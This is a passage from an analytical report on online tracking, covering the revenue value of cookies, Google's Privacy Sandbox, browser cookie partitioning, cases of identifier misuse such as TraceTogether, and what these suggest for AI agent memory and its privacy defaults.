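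| Bidder | No identifier | Identifier reveals a runner | Identifier reveals a customer of the shoe shop only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Sports shop | 0.90 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| Bank | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Price the winner pays | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.60 |

The publisher gains when the identifier attracts at least two keen bidders. In the last column, only the shoe shop is keen because the other bidders have learned that this visitor is not a likely customer, so the price is lower than it would be for an anonymous visitor. Most exchanges have since switched to auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, but a bidder that expects little competition can still bid low. Theory therefore can't determine whether tracking raises a publisher's income.

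### What the estimates mean for one website

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) used sales records from an ad exchange to study AdChoices, the scheme through which the American advertising industry has let people opt out of behavioural targeting since 2010. Impressions shown to people who had opted out fetched 52% less than similar impressions shown to everyone else. Only 0.23% of American impressions came from opted-out users, who tended to be more technically sophisticated than most, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen if everybody opted out.

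Marotta and colleagues examined one week of ad sales in May 2016 on 60 websites belonging to a large media company. Impressions with a cookie averaged $1.18 per thousand and those without averaged $0.74, but the two groups also differed in browser, device and country. To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated how likely each impression was to come with a cookie and gave extra weight to the unlikely cases. The averages were then $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without. In a version of the model that measures proportional changes, a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%.

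A publisher that sells 10 million impressions a month at $2 per thousand earns $20,000. If it lost all identifiers, it would earn $9,600 under Johnson and colleagues' estimate and about $19,200 under the 4% estimate.

The 4% figure probably understates the loss. The dollar averages, $1.02 and $0.93, differ by about 9%, which would leave the publisher with $18,300. The dollar averages matter more to a publisher because a few expensive impressions contribute heavily to its income. Marotta and colleagues also adjusted for the winning advertiser's characteristics. But a cookie helps determine who wins, so this adjustment may have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure.

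Randomised experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because chance decides who loses their cookies. Google ran one in 2019 and found that news sites lost 62% of their revenue on average. Google sells advertising and so has an interest in the result, but a later experiment gave outsiders access. In early 2024 Chrome switched off third-party cookies for a random group of users, under the supervision of the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) analysed over 200 million impressions on more than 5,000 publishers' sites and put the loss at 29.1%. The version published in 2026 put it at about 35%, and at about 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research. The CMA's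 *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) used results from several advertising companies and put the loss at around 30% per impression, even though those companies could use Google's replacement tools.

| Estimate | Who went without cookies | Revenue left from $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues, proportional model | Users whose browsers had none, 2016 | $19,200 |
| Marotta and colleagues, dollar averages | The same users | $18,300 |
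| Gu and colleagues, 2025 version | Randomly chosen Chrome users, 2024 | $14,200 |
| Boston University, 2026 version | The same experiment | $13,000 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Users who had opted out | $9,600 |

The best current estimate is a loss of about a third for a typical publisher whose visitors lose their cookies while other publishers' visitors keep theirs.

### Who keeps the money

Intermediaries take part of what advertisers spend before it reaches the publisher. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a survey of spending by members of the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, put intermediaries' costs at 25.9% of spending in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, advertisers would have to spend about $27,000 for the example publisher to receive $20,000, and intermediaries would keep $7,000. The largest fees go to the platforms that sell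 space for publishers (12 to 13% of spending) and those that buy it for advertisers (7 to 8%). Advertisers also pay 3 to 5% for data about audiences. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put the total at 27.2% in the second quarter.

These terms are better than those publishers once had. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Guardian staff bought advertisements in their own newspaper in 2016 and found that as little as 30% of the money reached the paper. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the ANA survey omits agency and ad-serving fees and covers only advertisers who volunteered their data.

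EFF went beyond the data when it took the 4% estimate as evidence that tracking enriches the advertising industry and does little for publishers. Marotta and colleagues measured what publishers received, and only raised the possibility that intermediaries were keeping a much larger premium. Since most fees are a percentage of spending, an intermediary does lose money when prices fall, and one that serves thousands of websites loses money on all of them.

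Google is both an intermediary and a publisher. A US court ruled in 2025 that it held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Google's auction policies overcharged publishers for connecting them to advertisers and took away their control over their own prices. In September 2026 the judge ordered changes to the system but no breakup (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The European Commission had concluded that only the sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct (Constantin, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026).

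### Why a publisher cannot easily stop alone

If the example publisher gives up tracking out of respect for its readers, advertisers who want runners can find the same people on a rival's site. The publisher might lose a third of its income, some of it to the rival, and its readers would gain little because other sites would still track them. If every site stopped at once, each might lose much less, because advertisers would have no better-informed place to spend their budgets. Each publisher can therefore have good reason to track even if it would prefer a web without tracking.

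Apple began blocking third-party cookies in every iPhone browser in September 2020, and the effect on ad prices gives some evidence of this shift in spending. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) followed prices on American websites for a year afterwards. Prices for iPhone visitors fell below those for Android visitors, then caught up by about June 2021. The average website lost only 1.2% per impression on iPhones, although large sites lost more. Prices for desktop visitors, most of whom advertisers could still track, rose by 3.7%, but that gain also faded. The researchers suspect that the industry developed other ways to target people. If so, publishers recovered partly because the privacy protection weakened. The researchers measured prices per impression and had no data on total revenue.

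A rule that applied to everyone might still be expensive. Using Yahoo's auction records, *The Impact of Privacy Measures on Online Advertising Market* models a complete ban on third-party cookies and predicts that publishers' revenue would fall by 40% and advertisers' net benefit by 18%. The prediction depends on the model being right about how bidders would behave, but it gives reason to doubt that the losses would disappear if everyone stopped using these cookies.

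The rule would also have to cover companies that don't need third-party cookies. Google knows what people type into its search engine and what they watch on YouTube. The CMA found some evidence that Google's own sites would lose less than the open web, although YouTube's losses were within the range that other advertising companies reported. A ban on only third-party cookies could therefore move money from small publishers to the company with the most data of its own.

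### The government as a customer

US agencies have also bought location data that apps collected for advertising. An agency can buy this data from a broker without having to justify the request, which police normally must do to get push records from Apple.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a week or more of a phone's location history from a phone company. The ruling did not settle whether agencies may buy similar data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden's office that it did not think the ruling applied to purchases. It also said it had let staff search data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. Federal law restricts phone and internet companies from passing customers' records to the government, but it was written before the modern trade in app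 data and does not clearly cover brokers who have no dealings with the customer.

Official reviewers have criticized government purchases of commercial data. In a January 2022 report, released in June 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence said that commercial data now included sensitive information on nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. The panel accepted that the data was valuable to intelligence work and recommended that agencies start by cataloguing what they were buying. In September 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies, including the border and immigration services, had used purchased phone location data without the privacy assessments the law required, and that one employee had used it to track colleagues.

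In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for such purchases. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict purchases by its own agencies.

### Personalisation and free services

Defenders of personalisation argue that it also benefits the people whose data is used. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, compares it to a concierge who saves people from repeating themselves and helps them choose among an overwhelming number of products. It cites Netflix, where recommendations drove more than 80% of viewing by 2016, and applies the same reasoning to AI assistants that remember a user's diet or writing style. Business groups add that tracking pays for free content. CalChamber's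 *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of AB 566* (2025), written against a Californian bill on opting out, predicted fewer websites and less diverse content if many people used a universal opt-out.

The example of Netflix using its own customers' viewing history to recommend its own programmes is persuasive, but it doesn't show that people want a company they have never dealt with to follow them from site to site. The tiny share of people who opted out through AdChoices doesn't show this either, because opting out meant finding a small icon and visiting a special website, and few people change a default.

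The evidence on whether tracking restrictions reduce free content is mixed. Kircher and colleagues cite research that found the GDPR had little effect on the quantity or quality of websites, and other research that found a considerable drop in children's videos after YouTube stopped targeting advertisements at children. They explain the difference by noting that many Europeans remained trackable under the GDPR, partly because websites broke the rules, whereas YouTube's creators had no trackable audience left. The claim that restrictions threaten free services is therefore most credible where a restriction is complete and sellers have few other ways to earn money.

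Even where that argument succeeds, it justifies only advertising that pays for the service the user is using. It cannot justify GM's data sales to insurers, since the drivers had already paid for their cars.

### What AI providers earn from people who do not pay

An AI assistant costs more to give away than a web page. Each answer uses computing power, so a free user who asks twice as many questions costs the provider roughly twice as much. Even subscriptions may not cover heavy use. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

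In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and over 50 million consumer subscribers, so about 94% of users paid nothing. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in about $1 billion a month, or $1.11 per weekly user. Business customers add to that, but OpenAI also has to pay for research and new models.

Ordinary web advertising would do little to close such a gap. At $2 per thousand impressions, a free user would have to see about 550 advertisements a month to bring in another $1.11. A provider that turns to advertising, as OpenAI has begun to do, therefore needs much higher prices, which advertisers pay when they know what somebody is about to buy. This is often clear from the user's question. Somebody who asks which running shoes suit flat feet has described the purchase, so the provider can sell that advertising space without any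 memory of earlier conversations.

How much agent memory would add is unknown. Remembering a user's budget or injury might attract a second keen bidder, or it might convince most advertisers not to bid. The cookie studies cannot be used to estimate the amount, because a web page reveals far less about its reader's intentions than a typed question does. But memory is tempting for the same reason GM's records were. The provider already keeps it to give better answers, and using it again costs little.

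Competition could push providers in the same direction. Schneier, in *AI and Spying*, predicts that once some companies use conversations for marketing, others "won't be able to resist", because advertisers will demand it. Companies can stop, however, and he gives the example of Google, which no longer uses the content of Gmail messages to choose advertisements. Schneier thinks Google stopped because the keywords it extracted were too poor to be useful, though this is an inference about its motives. If he is right, the Gmail case is a discouraging precedent for AI providers, whose models understand what people write far better than a keyword search did. Subscribers and business customers give providers a reason to resist, because a provider that depends on their fees could lose more from a breach of trust than it would earn from advertisers.

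## Attempts to prevent or reverse tracking: which worked and why

A publisher that stops tracking while its rivals continue loses money to them, so most attempts to limit tracking have tried to change the rules for every site at once. RFC 2109 tried this in 1997 by requiring browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, but browser makers ignored it. Two later schemes also failed, one because it relied on websites to describe their conduct honestly and the other because it relied on them to respect a request not to track.

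### P3P and Do Not Track

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a site write its privacy policy in code so that a browser could compare it with the user's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted it as a web standard in April 2002, promising people more control over their personal information (W3C, 2002). Internet Explorer was the only browser to make meaningful use of P3P, according to IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010). A site could send a compact policy, a row of short codes, with each cookie. By default, Internet Explorer rejected a third-party cookie if it had no compact policy or if the codes indicated that the company collected identifying information without offering a choice.

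A policy listed only what a site did, so leaving out a code amounted to a denial, and the browser did not object to policies that were incomplete or nonsensical. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Internet Explorer's default settings accepted cookies sent with 98% of the faulty policies. Some errors were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites had copied identical invalid policies recommended as a way around the blocking. According to Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013), the company's engineers exposed a misleading policy in February 2012. The policy was Google's and read "This is not a P3P policy!"

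Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. The FTC could have acted against deceptive policies, but Leon and colleagues knew of no case where it did. Out-Law News (2009) reported that Rigo Wenning, the W3C's privacy spokesman, blamed browser makers for P3P's failure. Work on the standard stopped in 2007, a year after *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) set out a revised version. Dobbs worked for DoubleClick, so the advertising industry was represented in this work, as it had not been when the IETF wrote RFC 2109.

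Do Not Track was much simpler, a line the browser added to every request to indicate that the user did not want to be tracked. Firefox offered the setting in 2011 and the other main browsers followed. The signal blocked nothing itself, so it worked only if the company receiving it chose to obey, and a W3C group of advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates never agreed on what obeying would require. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertising trade groups said they would disregard it because it no longer expressed a choice by the user. But if it stayed off by default, few people would send it. This repeated the 1997 argument over cookie defaults, except that advertising companies now had the final say instead of browser makers.

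The W3C group closed in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because fingerprinting scripts could use the signal as another identifying trait. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California, where the law requires businesses to treat it as a user's refusal to have their data sold. In 2022 the state obtained $1.2 million from the cosmetics chain Sephora, partly because the company had ignored the signal.

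### What Google's Privacy Sandbox did

Google launched the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019, and in January 2020 said it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. New tools built into the browser would do the same jobs for advertisers. Chrome, the most widely used browser, would enforce the change itself, so the plan did not rely on the goodwill of websites. Google worked on more than 25 proposals, and the two that helped advertisers decide which ads to show were Topics and Protected Audience.

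With Topics, Chrome sorted the sites a person visited into about 470 categories, such as travel or shopping, and identified the most common ones each week. When the person opened a page with ad space, an advertising company could ask Chrome for topics and receive up to three, one from each of the past three weeks. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, a company could receive only topics it had already observed for that person. Chrome also sometimes returned a random topic, so nobody could be sure an answer was true. An advertiser might learn that a person was interested in fitness, but not which running sites they had visited.

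Protected Audience handled retargeting, which means showing people advertisements for things they have already looked at.

1. Someone looks at running shoes in an online shop. The shop's advertising partner asks Chrome to add the browser to an interest group for those shoes.
2. Chrome stores the group on the person's own device, along with the partner's advertisements and its instructions for bidding.
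3. The person later opens a news site. Chrome runs an auction on the device, in which the stored groups can bid for the space.
4. Chrome displays the winning advertisement. The design was meant to keep the news site from learning that this reader had looked at shoes.

Researchers found gaps in both tools. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which topics collected over time helped to re-identify people, and others that found hidden channels in Protected Audience through which information could leak. The studies showed that these attacks were possible, but not that advertisers carried them out. Google made companies register and promise not to re-identify anyone. Like P3P, this safeguard depended on companies keeping their word. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel,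 2026) argues that nobody knew how Google would enforce the promise, and that a tool should not be open to abuse in the first place.

### Why Google kept third-party cookies

Google makes a browser and sells advertising, and its advertising rivals depended on the cookies it planned to remove. The UK's CMA (2025) feared that Google would take tracking away from other companies while keeping it for itself, and that moving auctions into Chrome would let Google influence their results in ways outsiders could not check. In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google to consult other companies, involve the regulators in the design and not favour its own advertising business. Criteo, a French advertising rival of Google, later estimated from its own tests that the share of Google's Ad Manager could rise from 23% to 83% if the Sandbox replaced cookies, PPC Land reported.

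Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome several times. Its experiment in early 2024 covered only 1% of Chrome users, and in April it delayed the rest again. On 22 July 2024 Anthony Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge of the project, announced in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (Chavez, 2024) that Chrome would keep the cookies and ask each user to choose. On 22 April 2025 he announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) that Chrome would not ask users after all. He cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, regulators and advertisers, and said users could still change the existing setting. This second announcement came five days after a US monopoly ruling against Google. Chavez did not mention the ruling, and the timing alone doesn't show that it influenced him.

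Google retired Topics, Protected Audience and most of the other Privacy Sandbox tools on 17 October 2025, citing "low levels of adoption" (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day, because the CMA's concerns had rested on the plan to remove cookies. All fifteen organisations that answered the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, and some feared that Google would change its mind again.

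Two 2026 studies measured how much the tools were used. Beugin and colleagues combined Chrome's usage statistics from January 2020 to April 2026 with monthly crawls of the 100,000 most popular websites.

| Tool | Job | Highest share of page loads | Google's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Choosing advertisements by interest | 14% | Retired |
| Protected Audience | Retargeting | 5.7% | Retired |
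| Attribution Reporting | Measuring whether advertisements led to sales | 23.1% | Retired |
| Partitioned cookies | Keeping a separate cookie store for each site | 34.5% | Kept |
| User-Agent Client Hints | Giving sites browser details on request | 62% | Kept |

Use of the advertising tools grew in 2023, as the deadline for removing cookies approached, and had stopped growing by the third quarter of 2024, when Google abandoned the deadline. Grib and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites every week from June 2025 to January 2026 to measure the decline that followed. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, more than two months before Google retired it. Of 265 registered organisations, 50 used at least one of the tools in the first week and 41 in the last. Some figures looked steady only because Google was still using the tools. Shared Storage, a tool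 for keeping data across sites, lost 17 of its 20 users in July but remained on about a fifth of sites until Google's own DoubleClick dropped it in November.

Google's reason for retiring the tools was therefore accurate but incomplete. Advertising companies had a strong reason to rebuild their systems only while they expected to lose cookies, and Google removed that expectation. The tools might have struggled anyway. PPC Land reported that advertisers' spending fell by 42 to 67% in independent tests, compared with 14% in Google's own. Neither research team could ask the companies why they stopped, but both think a future replacement would need outside pressure, such as regulation.

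Client Hints, one of the surviving tools, weakened Chrome's cuts to its User-Agent header by letting sites request the missing details. Chrome grants every request. Beugin and colleagues found that the main scripts making these requests belonged to Google, Meta and Microsoft and were used for tracking, advertising, analytics or bot detection. The CMA described the real reduction in User-Agent information as "limited or non-existent".

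### How Safari and Firefox separated the cookies

Other browser makers restricted third-party cookies without waiting for a replacement. Safari blocks them by default, with a few exceptions, such as when an embedded service requests and is granted access. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers in 2019, and in 2022 it began partitioning all other third-party cookies, which means keeping them in a separate store for each site the user visits.

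A browser stores an ordinary cookie under the domain that set it, and a partitioned cookie under both that domain and the site shown in the address bar. It returns the partitioned cookie only when both match. The table shows how this affects the ad company that identified a reader as 4471.

| Page the reader opens | One shared store | A separate store for each site |
|---|---|---|
| News site | No cookie yet, so the server sets 4471 | No cookie yet, so the server sets 4471 |
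| Health site | 4471 | No cookie yet, so the server sets 8820 |
| News site again | 4471 | 4471 |

Partitioned cookies keep their ordinary uses. In *Explaining CHIPS*, Rijo (2026) gives the example of a chat window embedded in two shops. It can remember a customer throughout one shop, including at the checkout, but starts afresh in the other. Partitioning also disrupts cookie syncing. Two ad companies can still match their ID numbers for the reader of the news site, but neither will see those numbers on the health site.

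Chrome has supported partitioned cookies (CHIPS) since May 2023, but it partitions a cookie only if the company setting it asks. A chat service may ask, but a tracker has little reason to, since a partitioned cookie can't be used to recognize someone across sites. Grib and colleagues visited the same kinds of sites with Chrome and Firefox. In Chrome, third parties set ordinary cookies on about 70% of sites and partitioned ones on about 40%. DoubleClick set ordinary cookies on about 55% of sites and partitioned ones on about 12%, although its owner, Google, had promoted partitioned cookies. In Firefox, almost every third-party cookie was partitioned, and most apparent exceptions were cases like a zoom.com cookie on zoom.us, where one company owns both addresses.

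Firefox and Chrome can use the same technology, but their default settings differ. Apple and Mozilla could change their browsers' defaults without anyone's agreement and at little cost. Apple earns most of its money from devices. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine, but search advertising works without following people across sites.

Partitioning does not prevent tracking through fingerprints, IP addresses or an email address that a person types into two sites. Browser makers have added other default protections against fingerprinting. Brave, a smaller browser, began slightly altering the values it returns to fingerprinting scripts in 2020, Firefox added noise to canvas images in 2023, and Safari turned on similar protection for all users in 2025.

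### A serial number, a battery gauge, a Wi-Fi address and a contact log

In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Intel suggested that online shops could use it to check customers' identities and companies could use it to keep track of their computers. It would have been a stronger identifier than any cookie, because the owner could not delete it and every program would read the same number. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days, and Intel agreed to ship the chips with the number switched off. The German magazine *c't* then reported that software could switch it back on without the owner knowing. In 2000 Intel decided to leave the number out of its next processors. No other use for the number had become established, and Intel made its money by selling chips, so the number threatened its sales and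 dropping it cost the company little.

Browsers offered the Battery Status API so that a web page could, for example, save a draft before the battery ran out. In 2015 Łukasz Olejnik and three colleagues showed that Firefox on Linux reported the charge so precisely that scripts could estimate the battery's capacity. Two sites that read the same unusual value at the same moment could also infer that they had the same visitor. The next year Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan, at Princeton University, found two fingerprinting scripts that used the API. Mozilla first made the readings less precise and then, in March 2017, withdrew the feature from websites, though Chrome kept it. Few sites used it as intended, so removing it broke hardly anything.

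Every Wi-Fi device has a hardware address, and phones used to broadcast theirs whenever they looked for a network, so anyone with a receiver could record it. In 2013 a company fitted receivers to recycling bins in the City of London and logged the phones that passed, until the City told it to stop. Shops used the same method to measure how often customers returned. From 2014 iPhones sent invented addresses while searching, and by 2020 iPhones and most new Android phones also used a different invented address for each network they joined. This is partitioning applied to networks instead of websites. But in 2017 researchers at the US Naval Academy and their colleagues described a flaw that exposed the real address of every phone they tested, and in 2023 Apple fixed another that had revealed iPhones' real addresses to others on the same network.

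Contact tracing during the Covid pandemic comes closest to a controlled comparison, because two systems did the same job with different designs. Apple and Google released one of them, Exposure Notification, in May 2020. Phones near each other exchanged random codes by Bluetooth, changed their codes every 10 to 20 minutes, and deleted collected codes after 14 days. A person who tested positive could choose to upload the keys their phone had used to generate its codes. Other phones downloaded the keys and checked for matches themselves, so no health authority received a list of who had met whom.

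Singapore had launched its own app, TraceTogether, that March. Phones running it also exchanged changing codes, but the health ministry issued the codes and could link each one to a phone number. Phones kept their logs for 25 days, and infected users had to give them to the ministry. Ministers had said the data was only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand it under the criminal procedure code, and the government then confirmed that the police had already done so in a murder investigation. By then more than three quarters of residents had joined the scheme. In February parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

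Police could demand an individual's phone under either system, but Apple and Google's version had no central register linking codes to phone numbers. The companies also directly refused a second use of a contact-tracing app. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the health service app for England and Wales that would have asked infected people to upload a list of the venues they had visited. The health service had a good reason for wanting the list, and some people will find it troubling that two companies could overrule it, but it is hard to design a safeguard that blocks only bad requests.

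### Five conditions for drift

Comparing these cases suggests five conditions that make a second use likely.

1. **Persistence.** The identifier or record lasts long enough to connect separate events. Shops with Wi-Fi receivers had the same equipment and the same commercial interest after phones began changing their addresses, but could no longer follow most phones.
2. **Access by others.** Someone besides the user and the original service can read the data, or can compel its holder to hand it over. This is the main difference between TraceTogether and Exposure Notification.
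3. **Default collection that the user does not notice.** The default decides how many people a second use can reach.
4. **Someone who gains.** The gain may be money, as with GM's driving data, or evidence. The battery reading added little to a fingerprint, and only a few trackers bothered with it.
5. **No gatekeeper willing to refuse.** Firefox and Chrome faced the same trackers, but Mozilla separated the cookies by default and Google did not.

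In the table, a "yes" always favours drift, so a "no" in the gatekeeper column means that somebody did refuse.

| Case | Persistent | Others have access | Unnoticed default | Someone gains | No gatekeeper refuses | Second use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in early browsers | Widespread |
| Device fingerprints | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, extent uncertain |
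| GM telemetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sales to data firms |
| Push tokens | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Police evidence |
| Wi-Fi addresses, fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracking in shops and streets |
| Wi-Fi addresses, random | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Much reduced |
| Intel serial number | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | None established |
| Battery Status API | No | Yes | Yes | Slightly | No, in Firefox | A few scripts |
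| Exposure Notification | No | Mostly no | No | Yes | No | None known |
| TraceTogether | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Police investigation |

TraceTogether fits the third condition badly because its users knew that the app was recording their contacts but not that the police could obtain the records. The condition would fit better if it covered unnoticed uses as well as unnoticed collection, but then it would come close to the definition of function creep and explain much less. Push tokens fit badly for another reason, which is that Apple and Google could not lawfully ignore a valid court order. A gatekeeper therefore needs the power to refuse as well as the will.

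The gatekeeper condition also risks being circular. Intel looks like a willing gatekeeper because it gave in, and if it had held out it would have been grouped with GM. The condition can predict outcomes only if willingness is judged beforehand, most simply by asking whether the gatekeeper would lose money by refusing to allow tracking. By that test Intel and Mozilla were likely to refuse and Google was not. Hindsight affects the other scores too, since anyone filling in this table already knows how each case ended. And with five conditions and ten rows, several of which describe the same technology, nobody can calculate how much each condition matters or whether all five are necessary.

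### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

A list of well-known identifiers makes misuse look almost inevitable, because misused components get more coverage. Suppose engineers create 1,000 small components, and companies or governments misuse 20 of them. Journalists and researchers write about 10 of those 20 and 2 of the other 980. Someone who reads all this work will see a misuse rate of 83%, when the true rate is 2%.

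These figures are invented, but the mechanism is real, and the four comparison cases only partly correct for it because they are also famous. Intel's serial number was written about because people expected it to be misused, and the Battery Status API because researchers caught scripts misusing it. Both were near misses, so they are useful for learning what stopped a second use, but not for estimating how often components are never put to a second use.

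A fairer sample would include every component of some kind from the start, whatever became of it. Beugin and colleagues came close by following all 13 of the main Privacy Sandbox tools through their whole lives. They concluded that trackers were abusing one of them, Client Hints, for fingerprinting. One in 13 is not a general rate, because the researchers set out to measure use rather than misuse, many of the tools had barely any users to attract a second use, and privacy engineers had designed them to resist tracking. Without a general rate, the five conditions can help show which of two designs is more exposed, but not how likely either is to become a surveillance tool.

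### What the conditions predict for AI agents

The predictions below run to the end of 2029. That date is arbitrary, but it gives agents about as much time as passed between the invention of cookies and the DoubleClick scandal.

Agent memory is persistent, its provider can usually read it, and users may not notice what goes into it. Police, litigants and advertisers could all gain from it. The provider holds the data and is also the likely gatekeeper. Based on the five conditions, police and litigants will probably obtain memories through court orders, as they obtained push tokens, because this requires no market. Providers that depend on advertising will probably use memory to choose advertisements, with the setting on by default, while those that depend on subscriptions will probably be slower to do so. The advertising prediction fails if a large provider relies on advertising, keeps readable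 memories for most of its users, and still leaves them out of its advertising, or if subscription companies turn out to be no more restrained than the others. If providers instead encrypt memories so that they cannot read them, that would remove one of the conditions for the police prediction rather than refute it.

Tool interfaces always meet the second condition, since an agent cannot book a table without telling the restaurant's booking service something. The other conditions depend on whether the service receives a lasting identifier and whether anyone checks what it does with the data. Second uses should therefore appear first among companies whose tools, like X-Mode's location kit, serve many agents or apps. They should be rarer where an agent's maker reviews tools and expels offenders. Researchers could test these predictions by recording tool traffic. If popular tools receive only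 what each task requires, with no identifier that recurs between tasks, the first prediction is wrong. If reviewed and unreviewed tools pass on equal amounts of personal data, that would be evidence against the gatekeeper condition.

The prediction for agent identity schemes depends on whose key the agent presents. If each user has one lasting key, the prediction is that websites or their suppliers will use it to link visits, as ad companies did with third-party cookies, which users could at least clear. A separate key for each site should prevent this, as partitioning does, unless the agent also hands over an email address or something else that two sites can compare. The prediction fails if a scheme with one lasting key per user becomes common and investigators who look for linking find none. It also fails if websites regularly link individual users' visits under a scheme that reveals only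 the agent's maker, without help from fingerprints, accounts or other identifiers.

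## What AI agents remember, and what users can see and delete

The predictions about agent memory assume that stored information lasts and that users do not notice what is stored. Researchers have tested both assumptions in commercial products, and the makers' help pages explain some of the results.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Agent makers do not publish the full details of their memory systems, but most work roughly as follows. Suppose a woman asks an agent to help her tell her manager that she cannot travel on Thursday because she is having treatment for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

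1. The model reads the conversation and writes the email.
2. The model, or a program running in the background, picks out facts that might be useful later and writes a note: "User has ulcerative colitis and has treatment on Thursdays."
3. Software stores the note under her account as plain text, as a vector, or as both. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts about similar things have similar vectors.
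4. A month later she asks for an email to her landlord, apologising for missing Thursday's inspection of her flat. The software turns this request into a vector and looks for stored notes with similar ones. The note about Thursdays is a close match.
5. The software copies the note into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model writes that she missed the inspection because of her treatment for colitis.

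If she sends the draft without reading it closely, her landlord learns about her illness. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information has reached someone the original setting's norms did not cover. Deleting the note would have prevented this, but the same note would be useful if she asked for recipes.

Agents can hold such information in several forms. A saved memory is a separate note, which the user can usually read and delete. An agent that can recall past chats searches old conversations or uses a summary of them, so it can bring up a user's remark even if no saved memory of it exists. A hidden profile is any information about the user that the agent can use but the user cannot see.

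ChatGPT's memory has moved from saved notes towards automatic summaries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2024 version as relying on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Recall of past chats, added in 2025, uses a background process. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a more capable version of that process, which combines many conversations into one summary and keeps revising it.

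### Defaults and controls

| Agent | Memory if the user does nothing | What the user can inspect | What deletion involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | A summary, or a list of saved memories | Removing the memory, the chat and any other source |
| Claude | On for personal plans | A list of topics, each open to editing | Deleting the memory separately from the chat |
| Gemini | On for past chats, off for connected apps | Information the user asked it to save | Deleting the chats and disconnecting the app |
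| Copilot | On in most countries | Its answer to "What do you know about me?" | Deleting the memory separately from the chat history |

These settings come from the makers' own pages, except for ChatGPT's default, which comes from *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of agent memory by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026). Of the seven memory products whose defaults they describe, only Mistral's leaves memory off.

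Claude's recall at first worked only when a user asked for it, which Anthropic presented as more private than constant background tracking, according to VentureBeat. By March 2026 Anthropic had given memory to both free and paying users and turned it on by default, Syracuse University told its staff and students. In February 2026, Google began extending Gemini's recall of past chats to free users worldwide (9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026)). Gemini asks before it connects to Gmail or Google Photos, but recall of past chats stays on even if the user taps "Not now", according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

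The makers also differ in how they treat sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude does not store information about subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user switches this on, and never stores government ID numbers or criminal history. Microsoft says that Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data". OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

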